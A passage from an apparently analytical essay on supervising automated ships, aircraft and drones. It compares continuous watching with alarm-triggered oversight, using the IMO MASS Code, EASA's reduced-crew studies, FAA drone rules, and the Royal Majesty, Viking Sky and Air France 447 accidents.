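Moving the watch to a remote operations centre addresses the shortage of seafarers more directly. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026), from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, describes ships that navigate themselves and notify people ashore when they need support. The SEAMLESS research project demonstrated such a voyage in June 2026, with remote operators monitoring it. SINTEF points out that one shore crew can oversee several vessels and its members can go home to their families. It also cites a 2021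 industry forecast that shipping would be about 89,000 officers short by 2026.

Kongsberg, a Norwegian maritime-technology company, wants to move jobs ashore in stages. Ship Technology's *Kongsberg steps up autonomous shipping project* reports that, after an earlier stage, the navigator's job would move ashore and then the master's, leaving nobody on board. Massterly, which Kongsberg set up with the shipping group Wilhelmsen, increased the number of vessels per shore operator from one in July 2025 to three in February 2026, with crews still aboard.

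Keeping the crews aboard is a sensible precaution, but it makes the trial hard to interpret. If a deckhand smells smoke and deals with it, nobody learns whether the operator ashore would have found out in time. A company could record every problem that the crew noticed before the shore centre did, and whether any alarm had sounded. Several years of these records would provide an estimate of how often people aboard catch problems that no trigger covers, which laboratory experiments have failed to provide.

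Research on shore operators is at an earlier stage than the commercial plans. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) studied the use of AI models that interpret images and text to recognise hazards, and had five people override a real autonomous boat in a harbour basin in Trondheim. The paper describes this test as formative, meaning that its purpose was to improve the design. In the accompanying interviews, experts imagined being a captain ashore responsible for ten ferries. This can show whether a screen makes sense to them, but not how they would cope if three ferries needed attention at the same time.

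Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports 12 reasons for low confidence among captains and mates on Norwegian ships, who are worried about safety. The researchers analysed written answers from 1,009 officers with a topic model, a statistical method that groups answers by the words that tend to occur together. The officers' jobs are at stake, which may bias their answers, but they also know better than most what goes wrong on a bridge. A topic model is good at finding common worries but tends to lose a remark about a fault that only one officer has seen, so a designer looking for novel failures would want to read the answers individually.

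### The code for autonomous ships

The main international rules for autonomous cargo ships are in a safety code that the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026 and that took effect on 1 July (IMO, 2026). The code is voluntary for now. It is meant to make autonomous and remotely controlled ships as safe as conventional ships are expected to be, and the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore.

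Someone can be responsible for a ship at all times without watching it at all times. The MASS Code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), calls for each ship to have a defined operational envelope that covers, among other things, how people and systems divide the work. The envelope applies to remote control as well as unattended operation. Other provisions deal with alerts and watchkeeping, and *The MASS Code*, a summary by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual, notes that requirements may vary with the mode of operation and the extent of automation. The amount of watching could therefore differ between a ship steered from ashore and one that steers itself.

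The older collision regulations are stricter about the lookout, requiring every vessel to keep a proper one by sight and hearing at all times. IMO also expects ships under the new code to comply with its mandatory conventions. Lehtovaara and Tervo thought that operating without continuous supervision would probably require fundamentally revising the law. ALERT's researchers plan to seek approval for a trial, then draft an amendment to the international watchkeeping rules that would make the arrangement permanent.

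A remote operations centre that takes on more ships may have to justify the increase. The code gives the example of a centre approved for one ship, where adding a second may require a review of the original assumptions. Each ship needs its own minimum safe staffing document, and a centre that runs several ships needs an approved plan for dividing up the watchkeeping. Staffing must account for emergencies as well as normal operation. These provisions give a regulator grounds to ask what happens when several ships need attention at once.

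The code's treatment of failures depends heavily on foreseeing them. The envelope has to cover "reasonably foreseeable degraded states", and a risk assessment has to consider foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. Each automated system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its own limits. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that designers have defined and can test. There may be several fallback states for failures identified at the design stage.

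A general fallback, like the weather and traffic limits that Rødseth suggested, can help with a novel failure only if the failure pushes some measured quantity outside the envelope. The code asks for independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk. This is sound advice for failures that assessors can rank, but they have to estimate the risk of other failures without knowing what those failures are.

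The rules may change as ships use them. At its December 2026 session, the committee is due to re-establish a working group to plan a phase for gathering experience with the voluntary code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The Maritime Executive quotes Jaeho Kang, co-chief executive of Avikus, predicting that the unmanned bridge will be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the code. If he is right, much of the early experience will come from large ships in empty seas, where serious failures are rare, so a few years without one would reveal little about the triggers.

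## Aircraft: smaller cockpit crews and one operator for many drones

Airliner manufacturers are proposing that one of the two pilots sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with the autopilot on. An alert would wake the sleeping pilot if something went wrong. Drone companies want to go much further and have one person supervise a whole fleet of aircraft that nobody on the ground can see.

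### What the second pilot does

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. In cruise the autopilot holds the aircraft's speed, heading and height, and the pilots share the remaining work. One is responsible for the flight path, while the other usually talks to air traffic control and checks the autopilot and the first pilot. If the first pilot mishears an instruction and sets the wrong heading, the second may notice before the aircraft has gone far. The second pilot won't always catch such errors, given that the pilots in the 747 simulator missed a quarter of their callouts.

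The pilots also watch each other for illness. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, list closing eyes, sweating, changes in skin colour and illogical inputs among the signs a co-pilot can notice. A co-pilot who sees something odd can ask a question and judge the answer. Because nobody has to list the symptoms beforehand, this check can catch human or machine failures that no designer anticipated.

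Airlines already let a pilot fly alone for short periods. European guidance allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes and then recover for 20 minutes before taking control. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others sleep. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would lengthen the solo period to about two and a half hours to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights.

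One pilot would still supervise the aircraft continuously while the other rested on call. The pilot at the controls would usually be the trigger, and could call the other for any reason, including a vague feeling that something is wrong. This makes a colleague a more flexible trigger than a list of alarms. But a pilot cannot report his own sudden stroke, or a mistake he doesn't know he has made.

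### The European study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of eMCO and of single-pilot operations, in which one pilot would fly the whole way. Researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran two simulator experiments. They then considered how each event that can interrupt a cruise, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, would differ with one pilot at the controls.

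A plane with a lone pilot would need a way to detect that the pilot had fallen ill. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to detect it, and 1.5 minutes on average. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but the average delay would be 7.5 minutes if the pilot was equally likely to fall ill at any moment. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, though perhaps not reliably through sunglasses or in poor light. Software that checks for illogical inputs would not help during a quiet cruise, when a healthy pilot makes no inputs either. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation.

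Waking the second pilot doesn't restore a full crew immediately. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. In the constrained-autonomy condition, D is a few seconds and R may be half an hour, so the lone pilot and the automation would have to manage without help.

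*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in which nine crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. The captain waited elsewhere in the building until the other pilot called. In one scenario, part of the hydraulic system overheated and set off a caution listed on the crew's checklist as a reason to call. Most of the lone pilots called immediately, and one dealt with the first items on the failure checklist before calling.

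In the other scenario, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critically ill. The checklist did not make clear when to call the captain, and the pilots called between 12 and 38 minutes into the scenario. Five of the nine waited more than 35 minutes, about a quarter of an hour after the cabin crew were due to report that the passenger was unconscious. The nine pilots had responded consistently to a listed fault, but they differed widely when they had to judge for themselves whether a situation was serious enough to call the captain.

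Almost all the pilots said that peer pressure could make them reluctant to wake a colleague, especially the captain, without good reason. In the threshold formula, a false alarm has worse consequences when it annoys the captain, so a junior pilot waits for stronger evidence. The consequences would be worse still if airlines used the extra rest to schedule longer flights. Some pilots feared that ending a rest period early could then make it impossible to reach the destination within the legal limits on flying time.

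In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot decided to divert without waiting for the captain to return and complete a recovery period. The crews later changed four of those decisions. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. Another pilot, under heavy workload, accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off a second warning.

To simulate recovery from sleep, the experiment barred captains from making decisions or acting at the controls for 15 minutes after the call. Several pilots found this artificial, and in five of the medical runs and six of the hydraulic ones the captain joined in before the 15 minutes were up. These captains had been awake all along, so their help was probably useful. Because people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia, a captain who had just woken might be just as keen to help but much less able to.

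A second pilot does not guarantee safety either. One captain in the medical scenario returned to the cockpit and also chose Lisbon without noticing the closure. Air France Flight 447 had two pilots at the controls when it got into trouble over the Atlantic in 2009, and it still crashed.

A smaller experiment used pilots who had actually been asleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning. For three crews, the rest period ended after 67 minutes with news that an airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews had a full rest and faced the same fire 40 minutes after the rest ended. Both groups worked through the emergency steps at about the same speed. But one of the three pilots whose rest had been cut short felt unfit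 to act, and the other pilot in his crew had to complete the steps alone.

With such small numbers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of unfit pilots runs from 1 to 91 per cent. More troubling, four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots flying alone thought they had briefly fallen asleep. An eMCO flight relies on the solo pilot both to fly the aircraft and to decide when to call for help.

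The lone pilot is also the main defence against failures that produce no warning. Rutten and colleagues give the example of false GPS signals that show the aircraft in a plausible but wrong position. Detecting them depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness, and it is hard to stay alert through two and a half hours of cruising alone.

### The dispute over safety

The study mainly concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls, which is different from showing that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor pilots and support handovers, but did not provide the details needed to judge those systems.

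Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of aircraft designed for eMCO, and Travel Tomorrow reported that flights could begin as early as 2027 or 2028. Airbus argues that its new technology would let pilots organise their cockpit time better during the cruise. AviTrader also reports the argument that the most advanced airliners, such as the A350, would be suitable for solo cruising because they exceed the minimum safety standards. The simulator results give this some support. Pilots found the A350's double hydraulic failure manageable because the autopilot kept working, and said it would have been much harder in an older type.

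Pilot fatigue also supports the manufacturers' case. Many pilots in the study's survey said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. eMCO should therefore be compared with two pilots who may both be tired, and a planned nap could be safer than an unplanned one. But the study could not establish whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested overall.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, thinks the real purpose of eMCO is to stretch the limits on flight time, and says the industry's next step would be single-pilot flying. Rutten and colleagues assume in their economic analysis that the limits will stay as they are, and so expect no significant savings. Yet their definition of eMCO describes flight time "extended by means of rest in flight". The association's suspicion is reasonable, because without longer flights or smaller crews, airlines would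 be paying for new equipment and training and getting little back. Pilots' jobs are at stake, but researchers working for the regulator reached the same view on the main safety question.

EASA accepted the conclusion and redirected its work towards new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. The agency will consider smaller crews only after systems that reduce workload or detect incapacitation have been proven on those flights. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had already moved its decision back from 2027. *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), from ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, warns that pressure for smaller crews continues.

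Testing incapacitation monitors while there are still two pilots in the cockpit could also reveal what the monitors miss, because the other pilot may notice a problem first. Keeping crews aboard remotely supervised ships could reveal missed problems in the same way. But pilots are rarely incapacitated, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one case in 100 would take about 300 real cases in a row without a miss.

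### Consent and exception

An operator can follow everything a single drone does, but has to leave some decisions to software when controlling several. In management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. In management by exception, the software announces the action and goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

Management by consent is a form of continuous supervision. Management by exception is harder to classify because it depends on whether the operator reads the announcements. An operator who reads every one is supervising continuously, but if the operator is busy with another aircraft, the action goes ahead without anyone looking at it.

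The difference between consent and exception therefore matters most when the operator is overloaded. Suppose each drone proposes 20 actions an hour, one of them wrong, and the operator can properly examine 60 proposals an hour and recognises every wrong one they examine.

| Drones per operator | Proposals per hour | Under consent | Under exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | No backlog | No wrong actions |
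| 4 | 80 | 20 actions still waiting after an hour | 1 wrong action carried out |
| 8 | 160 | 100 actions still waiting after an hour | 5 wrong actions carried out |

When one operator has too many drones to supervise, management by consent causes delays and management by exception lets errors through. A delay is usually safer than an error if the drone can hover, but not if its battery is running out or it is flying towards a mast. The operator may also clear the backlog by approving proposals without reading them, in which case management by consent lets through as many errors as management by exception.

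In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent and management by exception with manual control. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and 95 per cent correct for others, and they weren't told which. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under management by exception or manual control, but the effects on workload, awareness of the situation and trust varied with the number of drones and the reliability of the advice.

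The experiment is some evidence for asking for approval, but it had only twelve participants, and operators would probably check less carefully if the advice were wrong once in 10,000 times instead of once in 20.

Even experienced professionals can approve actions they should have stopped. In 2001, Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents under management by consent. Each descent included a conflict, either between the goals in an instruction from air traffic control or in the way the automation proposed to carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially when short of time. They were most likely to miss a problem with the automation when the automation did more than they expected. This is a concern for novel failures, because an approval step protects against them only if the person asked to approve can see that something unexpected is about to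 happen.

Neither experiment gives a safe number of drones per operator. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), who studied people redirecting simulated missiles in flight, found that performance declined significantly once operators were busy for about 70 per cent of the time. If each drone needs one minute of attention in every 20, one person could look after 20 drones with no time to spare, or 14 within the 70 per cent limit. This assumes the demands are spread evenly, but a sudden storm could make all 14 drones need attention at once, much as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars.

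### Flying out of sight

In the United States, Part 107, the current rule for most commercial drones, requires continuous supervision. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot, or a chain of observers, must keep the drone in view for the whole flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Part 107 also limits each pilot to one drone at a time unless the FAA waives the limit.

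Some companies already fly farther under individual permissions. dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (November 2026) reported that the FAA had let the company Skyways fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to an offshore Shell platform to simulate a delivery.

The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, from launch sites with controlled access, and the agency would have to approve each operation's area. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes two routes to approval. Lower-risk operations would need only a permit, and others would need a certificate. Permits would limit the aircraft's weight (to 55 pounds for delivery drones and 1,320 pounds for agricultural ones), the size of the fleet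 and the population density of the area below.

The proposal would replace the traditional pilot with an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for the whole operation, and a flight coordinator, who would oversee the aircraft in the air and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that a certificate does not suit the highly autonomous flight it has in mind, in which the person supervising is expected to have little or no involvement. This arrangement is much closer to condition-triggered supervision than anything regulators allow in an airliner.

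The proposal sets no general limit on the number of drones per coordinator. Instead, it limits the size of a company's fleet. For example, a company delivering packages under a permit can have at most 100 active aircraft. A fleet limit restricts how much harm one company's failures can cause, but it does not by itself prevent one person from having too many drones to watch.

Part 108 is not yet in force, and its details may change. The FAA sent a final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

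### Why drones are ahead of airliners

Regulators can allow looser supervision of small drones because a lapse is likely to do much less harm. A delivery drone that crashes in a thinly populated area will probably hit a field or a roof, and many drones can land or turn back on their own if they lose contact with the operator. An airliner carries hundreds of people and cannot stop and wait for help.

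Limits on weight and population density also reduce the harm from a failure whatever its cause, so they protect against novel failures, such as an unforeseen software fault, even if nobody detects them. They protect less against mid-air collisions, since even a small drone can bring down a helicopter. The FAA therefore describes keeping drones apart from other air traffic as one of its main objectives.

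Under the manufacturers' conditions for eMCO, one pilot may rest only if the autopilot is on, the aircraft has no serious faults and the crew expects no bad weather. These conditions make problems less likely during the solo period but do not limit the harm if one occurs, so the passengers still depend on somebody noticing it in time. Manufacturers can build a monitor for each listed failure, but they have not yet demonstrated a replacement for a second pilot who can notice unlisted ones.

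## Why triggers stay silent when a failure is new

A trigger can work as its designers intended and still raise no useful alert when the system fails in a way they did not expect. This happens in five main ways.

| Why no useful alert goes out | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing measures what is going wrong | The failure develops in a place or a quantity that has no sensor | The fire above the cockpit ceiling on Swissair Flight 111 |
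| The trigger relies on the same faulty input as the system | Both are wrong by the same amount, so they agree | The position alarm on the cruise ship Royal Majesty |
| Each event looks normal by itself | Only the sequence is wrong, and the trigger judges every event separately | The oil alarms on Viking Sky |
| A validity rule discards the telling data | Software treats an extreme reading as a sensor error | The stall warning on Air France Flight 447 |
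| Somebody has exempted the activity | The trigger is off in a situation that people consider safe or covered by something else | Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its own system was driving |

Changing the threshold seldom helps. If two values agree because they share an error, no limit on the difference between them will reveal it, and a reading that the software has discarded is never compared with the threshold. People tend to add validity rules and exemptions to reduce false alarms and make alerts more believable, but these rules can stop triggers from detecting real failures.

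### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. About 52 minutes later, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The following evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard were hurt.

When the receiver lost its satellites, it switched to dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance travelled according to the ship's compass and speed log. This method did not correct for the wind and sea that were pushing the ship west. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), from the US agency that later investigated the Tempe crash, explains why the autopilot's position alarm did not catch the error. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and compared it with the position from the receiver.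 On this voyage, the alarm would sound if the two were more than 200 metres apart:

alarm if |G − A| > 200 metres

Here G is the receiver's position and A is the autopilot's estimate. Normally G came from satellites and A from the compass and speed log, so a large difference meant that one of them was wrong. Once the cable had come loose, both came from the compass and speed log. If the ship's true position was P and the error from drift was e, then:

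G − A = (P + e) − (P + e) = 0

By the time the ship grounded, e was more than 150 times the alarm limit. Even if the crew had set the limit to 10 metres, the alarm would probably have stayed silent.

The receiver signaled the change, but no one noticed. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected its switch for a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check for that mark. STN Atlas's designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank data or a position that stopped changing, and a frozen position would have set off the alarm. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would read the mark. The NTSB added in a letter about the accident that the industry's data standard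 had no mode code for dead reckoning, because its drafters had not considered that a GPS receiver might use it.

Both companies had planned for GPS to fail, but neither had planned for how the other's equipment would handle the failure. The problem was new, but the NTSB concluded that the designers would probably have found it with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through how each component could fail and what would follow.

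The officers' checks had the same weakness as the alarm. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but they generally took it from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the autopilot. An independent radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, was working nearby. Near Bermuda the officers expected it to differ from GPS by up to a mile, so an automatic comparison would have needed a limit of at least a mile. The ship drifted at about half a knot on average, so its drift would have exceeded a one-mile limit after roughly two hours. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems make this comparison.

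Officers were on the bridge throughout the voyage, so the accident is also evidence against continuous supervision. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about when and where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. The lookouts then reported red lights that were not normally visible from the traffic lanes and, later, blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged their reports but did nothing.

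The lookouts had noticed effects of a failure that no alarm had detected, but the officer in charge believed the electronic map. He had some reason to trust it, because the position alarm had usually sounded when GPS reception failed on earlier voyages. The NTSB thought this had probably led the officers to treat the alarm's silence as evidence that the position was good.

### Viking Sky

Alarms sounded on Viking Sky before the 2019 blackout, but nothing connected them. Early accounts, including Porathe's, put the number of low-oil alarms that morning at 18, a figure that came from the investigators' interim report, according to newsinenglish.no's *Alarms rang before ship lost power* (2019). The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's final report, *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), lists only four. It also says that three generators were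 running because the fourth had a broken turbocharger.

All four alarms came from the oil tank of one generator, at 05:02, at 07:04 and twice at 09:04. The engineer on watch acknowledged each one and took no further action. Each cleared within a minute, and the system then removed it from the screen. A second generator's tank had set off an alarm the previous night.

Oil sloshing in a low tank would produce brief alarms like these. To reduce them, engineers could set a delay, typically 5 to 15 seconds, before a low reading triggered an alarm. Each alarm looked like a passing disturbance by itself, but several from the same tank, with a storm forecast, were a reason to add oil.

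A rule that kept an alarm on the screen after three dips in one tank within six hours would have triggered at 09:04, almost five hours before the blackout at 13:58. Such a rule is easy to write after the accident, but beforehand its designer would have had to pick it out from many possible combinations. A system with only 100 types of alarm has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, without counting differences in order or timing.

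The engineers also had reasons to disregard the alarms. About 50 alarms of all kinds went off during the watch from four to eight, and about 150 during the next. The system gave an open refrigerator door the same priority as an engine shutting down for lack of oil pressure. The remote oil readings often disagreed with the crew's hand measurements, and an error in the computer model made the calculated volume for one tank 568 litres too low.

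The crew had lowered the alarm limits over time, probably to reduce the number of alarms, according to NSIA. One generator's limit fell from 4.5 cubic metres in February 2017 to 3.0 that July, and was below 2.3 by the day of the accident. Under the July 2017 limits, the remote readings on 22 March would have put all three running generators in alarm a day before the blackout. Soon after the accident, the Norwegian Maritime Authority stated that the oil level had been relatively low but within set limits when the ship began crossing the exposed stretch of coast where it lost power. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance because the crew had lowered those limits.

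Scheduled checks did not help either. The crew measured the tanks by hand on the morning of the accident and thought the levels were normal, but nobody had told them the minimum safe level.

This failure was only partly new. Every ship's engineer knows that an engine needs oil, but unexpectedly little rolling caused the blackout. International rules require engines to keep running while a ship rolls 22.5 degrees and pitches 7.5 degrees. At the first shutdown, Viking Sky was rolling about 10 degrees and pitching about 1. Simulations after the accident indicated that the pipe drawing oil from the tank could suck in air at angles within the required range, so NSIA concluded that the tank design broke the rules. NSIA also found that the accident would probably not have happened if the tanks had been filled to the highest level the engine maker recommended.

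### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to support it. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

The 2012 final report by France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, explained why the stall warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds, while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. The warning depended on small vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. A vane needs enough airflow to give a reliable reading, so the software rejected the angle whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. This prevented false warnings, for instance while the aircraft was moving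 slowly on the ground.

An airliner in normal flight never goes slower than 60 knots. But in the stall, the nose was so high, and the air met the probes at such a steep angle, that the measured speed fell below that. The software therefore discarded the angle reading when the angle was most extreme, and the warning stopped. When the pilots briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. To the pilots, it could have seemed that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

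The captain had been resting and had not seen how the trouble began. He returned to the cockpit seconds after the most important warning stopped.

A continuous warning might not have saved the aircraft, because the pilots did not recover from the stall during the 54 seconds when the warning was sounding. The design flaw is still worth correcting. Software can keep a warning on until valid readings show that the danger has passed, instead of turning it off when readings are missing. But a broken sensor could then leave a false warning sounding for the rest of the flight, which would distract the pilots and teach them to distrust it.

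### When a watcher catches more

These accidents show how triggers miss novel failures, but not whether full-time watching would catch more failures overall. That depends on how common novel failures are. Let u be the share of all failures that are novel, so that the trigger's coverage is 1 − u. The trigger detects a share h of known failures and a share g of novel ones. A watcher detects w of the known failures and v of the novel ones. (The earlier coverage calculation used w for the quantity that is v here.) The shares of all failures detected are:

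trigger: (1 − u)h + ug

watcher: (1 − u)w + uv

The trigger's advantage on known failures is (1 − u)(h − w), and the watcher's advantage on novel ones is u(v − g). Setting these equal and solving for u gives the break-even share:

u* = (h − w) / ((h − w) + (v − g))

If the trigger is better at detecting known failures and the watcher is better at detecting novel ones, the trigger detects more failures overall when u is below u*, and the watcher detects more when u is above it.

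Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the trigger detects 95 per cent of known failures and 10 per cent of novel ones, while the watcher detects 75 and 40 per cent. Then u*, the share of novel failures at which both detect the same number, is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30), or 40 per cent. If only 10 per cent of failures are novel, the trigger detects many more failures than the watcher. But if each novel failure does ten times as much harm as a known one, the failures the watcher detects account for more harm.

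| Out of 1,000 failures | Trigger | Watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures detected, out of 900 | 855 | 675 |
| Novel failures detected, out of 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Total missed | 135 | 285 |
| Harm from misses, if a known failure counts as 1 and a novel one as 10 | 945 | 825 |

The watcher misses more than twice as many failures but allows less harm. If a novel failure does k times as much harm as a known one, the two arrangements allow equal harm when:

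k = (1 − u)(h − w) / (u(v − g))

In this example k is 0.18 / 0.03, or 6. The result is sensitive to v. If the watcher caught only 20 per cent of novel failures, a novel failure would have to be 18 times as harmful before watching became the better choice, compared with three times if the watcher caught 70 per cent.

One reason to expect k to be greater than 1 is that nobody has built a safeguard or practised a response for a failure that nobody anticipated. Viking Sky's engineers had never drilled recovery from a full blackout without a standby generator, and they took 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors working again. But designers think hardest about the worst things that could happen, so many of the failures they overlook are probably minor. So k could be greater or less than 1, and the average may depend on a few disasters too rare to measure.

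The formulas also treat v as fixed, but a reliable trigger discourages people from checking for themselves. Without a position alarm, the Royal Majesty's officers might have compared GPS with Loran-C more often. A company therefore cannot assume that a trigger and a watcher together will catch everything that either would have caught alone.

### Triggers on consequences

A supporter of condition-triggered supervision could reply that a trigger set on a consequence can catch failures whose causes its designers never thought of, which raises g. Examples are the alarm for land ahead on the proposed unattended bridge and an alarm for low oil pressure, which can result from a leak, a broken pump or air in the pipe.

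The Royal Majesty had such a trigger, a depth alarm that was supposed to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. The NTSB found that at this setting it would have sounded several times before the grounding, perhaps as much as 40 minutes beforehand. Setting it required no knowledge of antenna cables or data standards.

The cost is time, because a consequence appears later than its cause. In both ship accidents the difference was many hours.

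| Ship | Earliest sign of the cause | Sign of the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | GPS receiver loses its satellites, about 33 hours before the grounding | Shallow water under the keel, up to 40 minutes before the grounding |
| Viking Sky | First low-oil alarm that morning, almost 9 hours before the blackout | Low oil pressure, 21 minutes before the blackout |

Forty minutes is plenty of time to turn a ship around, but the engineers on Viking Sky had only 21 minutes between the first pressure alarm and the blackout. They began refilling the tanks 14 minutes after the blackout. If they had needed the same 14 minutes after the first alarm, they would have started at 13:51, when two generators had already shut down but the ship still had power.

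So g depends on how many novel failures disturb something that a trigger measures, and on how often the alert comes early enough. Suppose 80 per cent of novel failures eventually do so, and half of those alerts arrive in time. Then g is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, the same as for the watcher in the example. Since the trigger is also better at known failures, it does better overall however common novel failures are. But if only one alert in eight arrives in time, g falls to 10 per cent and the break-even share returns to 40 per cent.

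The reply is therefore strong when many causes lead to the same measurable state, that state appears well before any harm, and the sensor doesn't depend on whatever has failed. Depth meets these conditions for a ship approaching a gently sloping shoal, but not for one approaching a steep rock. The stall warning on Flight 447 also responded to a consequence, the angle of the airflow, regardless of its cause. The warning worked at first, but it relied on an airspeed reading to decide whether the angle was valid, so it lost its independence when it was most needed.

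Some failures have no measurable effect until they cause harm. A cancer that screening software wrongly scores as low-risk may show no further sign until the patient has symptoms, perhaps two years later. A second reading of randomly selected scans could find the cancer sooner, but an alarm triggered by measurable effects would not go off until the symptoms appeared.

Triggers set on consequences also go off when the consequence is harmless. Shallow water is dangerous at sea but normal in a harbour, where the Royal Majesty's depth alarm would have sounded continuously. The ship's officers therefore set the alarm to 0 metres in port, and it was still at 0 when the ship reached the shoals.

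## Finding failures that nobody anticipated

A depth alarm works only if somebody has chosen the quantity to measure and its limit. An anomaly detector learns from past records what normal operation looks like and triggers when operation departs from that pattern, so nobody has to list the faults. People still decide which measurements it receives and how large a departure justifies calling a supervisor.

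### How an anomaly detector learns

The simplest detector learns the average of each reading and how much it usually varies, then scores each new reading by its distance from the average. A better detector also learns which readings move together.

Suppose an engine's speed and fuel flow have a correlation of 0.9. One morning the speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the fuel flow is 1.5 below. Neither reading is remarkable by itself, because each strays at least that far about 13 per cent of the time. The detector can score the pair with a measure called the Mahalanobis distance, d:

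d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

x and y are the two readings' departures from average, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the readings. If both readings were 1.5 standard deviations above average, d would be about 1.5. If one were 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, d would be 6.7, which would almost never happen by chance, but separate alarms set at three standard deviations would not go off.

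The detector's score doesn't identify the cause, which might be a damaged propeller, a faulty fuel meter or something no engineer has seen before, so someone has to investigate. If the fuel meter was already faulty when the detector was trained, the detector treats the fault as normal.

### Airline flight data

Airlines routinely download flight-recorder data to look for unsafe flying. The usual method, exceedance detection, checks a list of readings against fixed limits, such as the maximum speed at 1,000 feet on the approach. *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data* (Das, Li and colleagues, 2012) compared exceedance detection with two anomaly detectors, using the last 6 nautical miles of 25,519 flights into one European airport.

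ClusterAD aligns the flights at the moment of touchdown and turns each flight's readings into a point in a space with many dimensions. Similar flights form clusters, and ClusterAD flags flights far from every cluster. It can learn several normal ways of landing without anyone specifying the number in advance. MKAD, which NASA researchers developed, also compares the order in which settings such as autopilot modes change.

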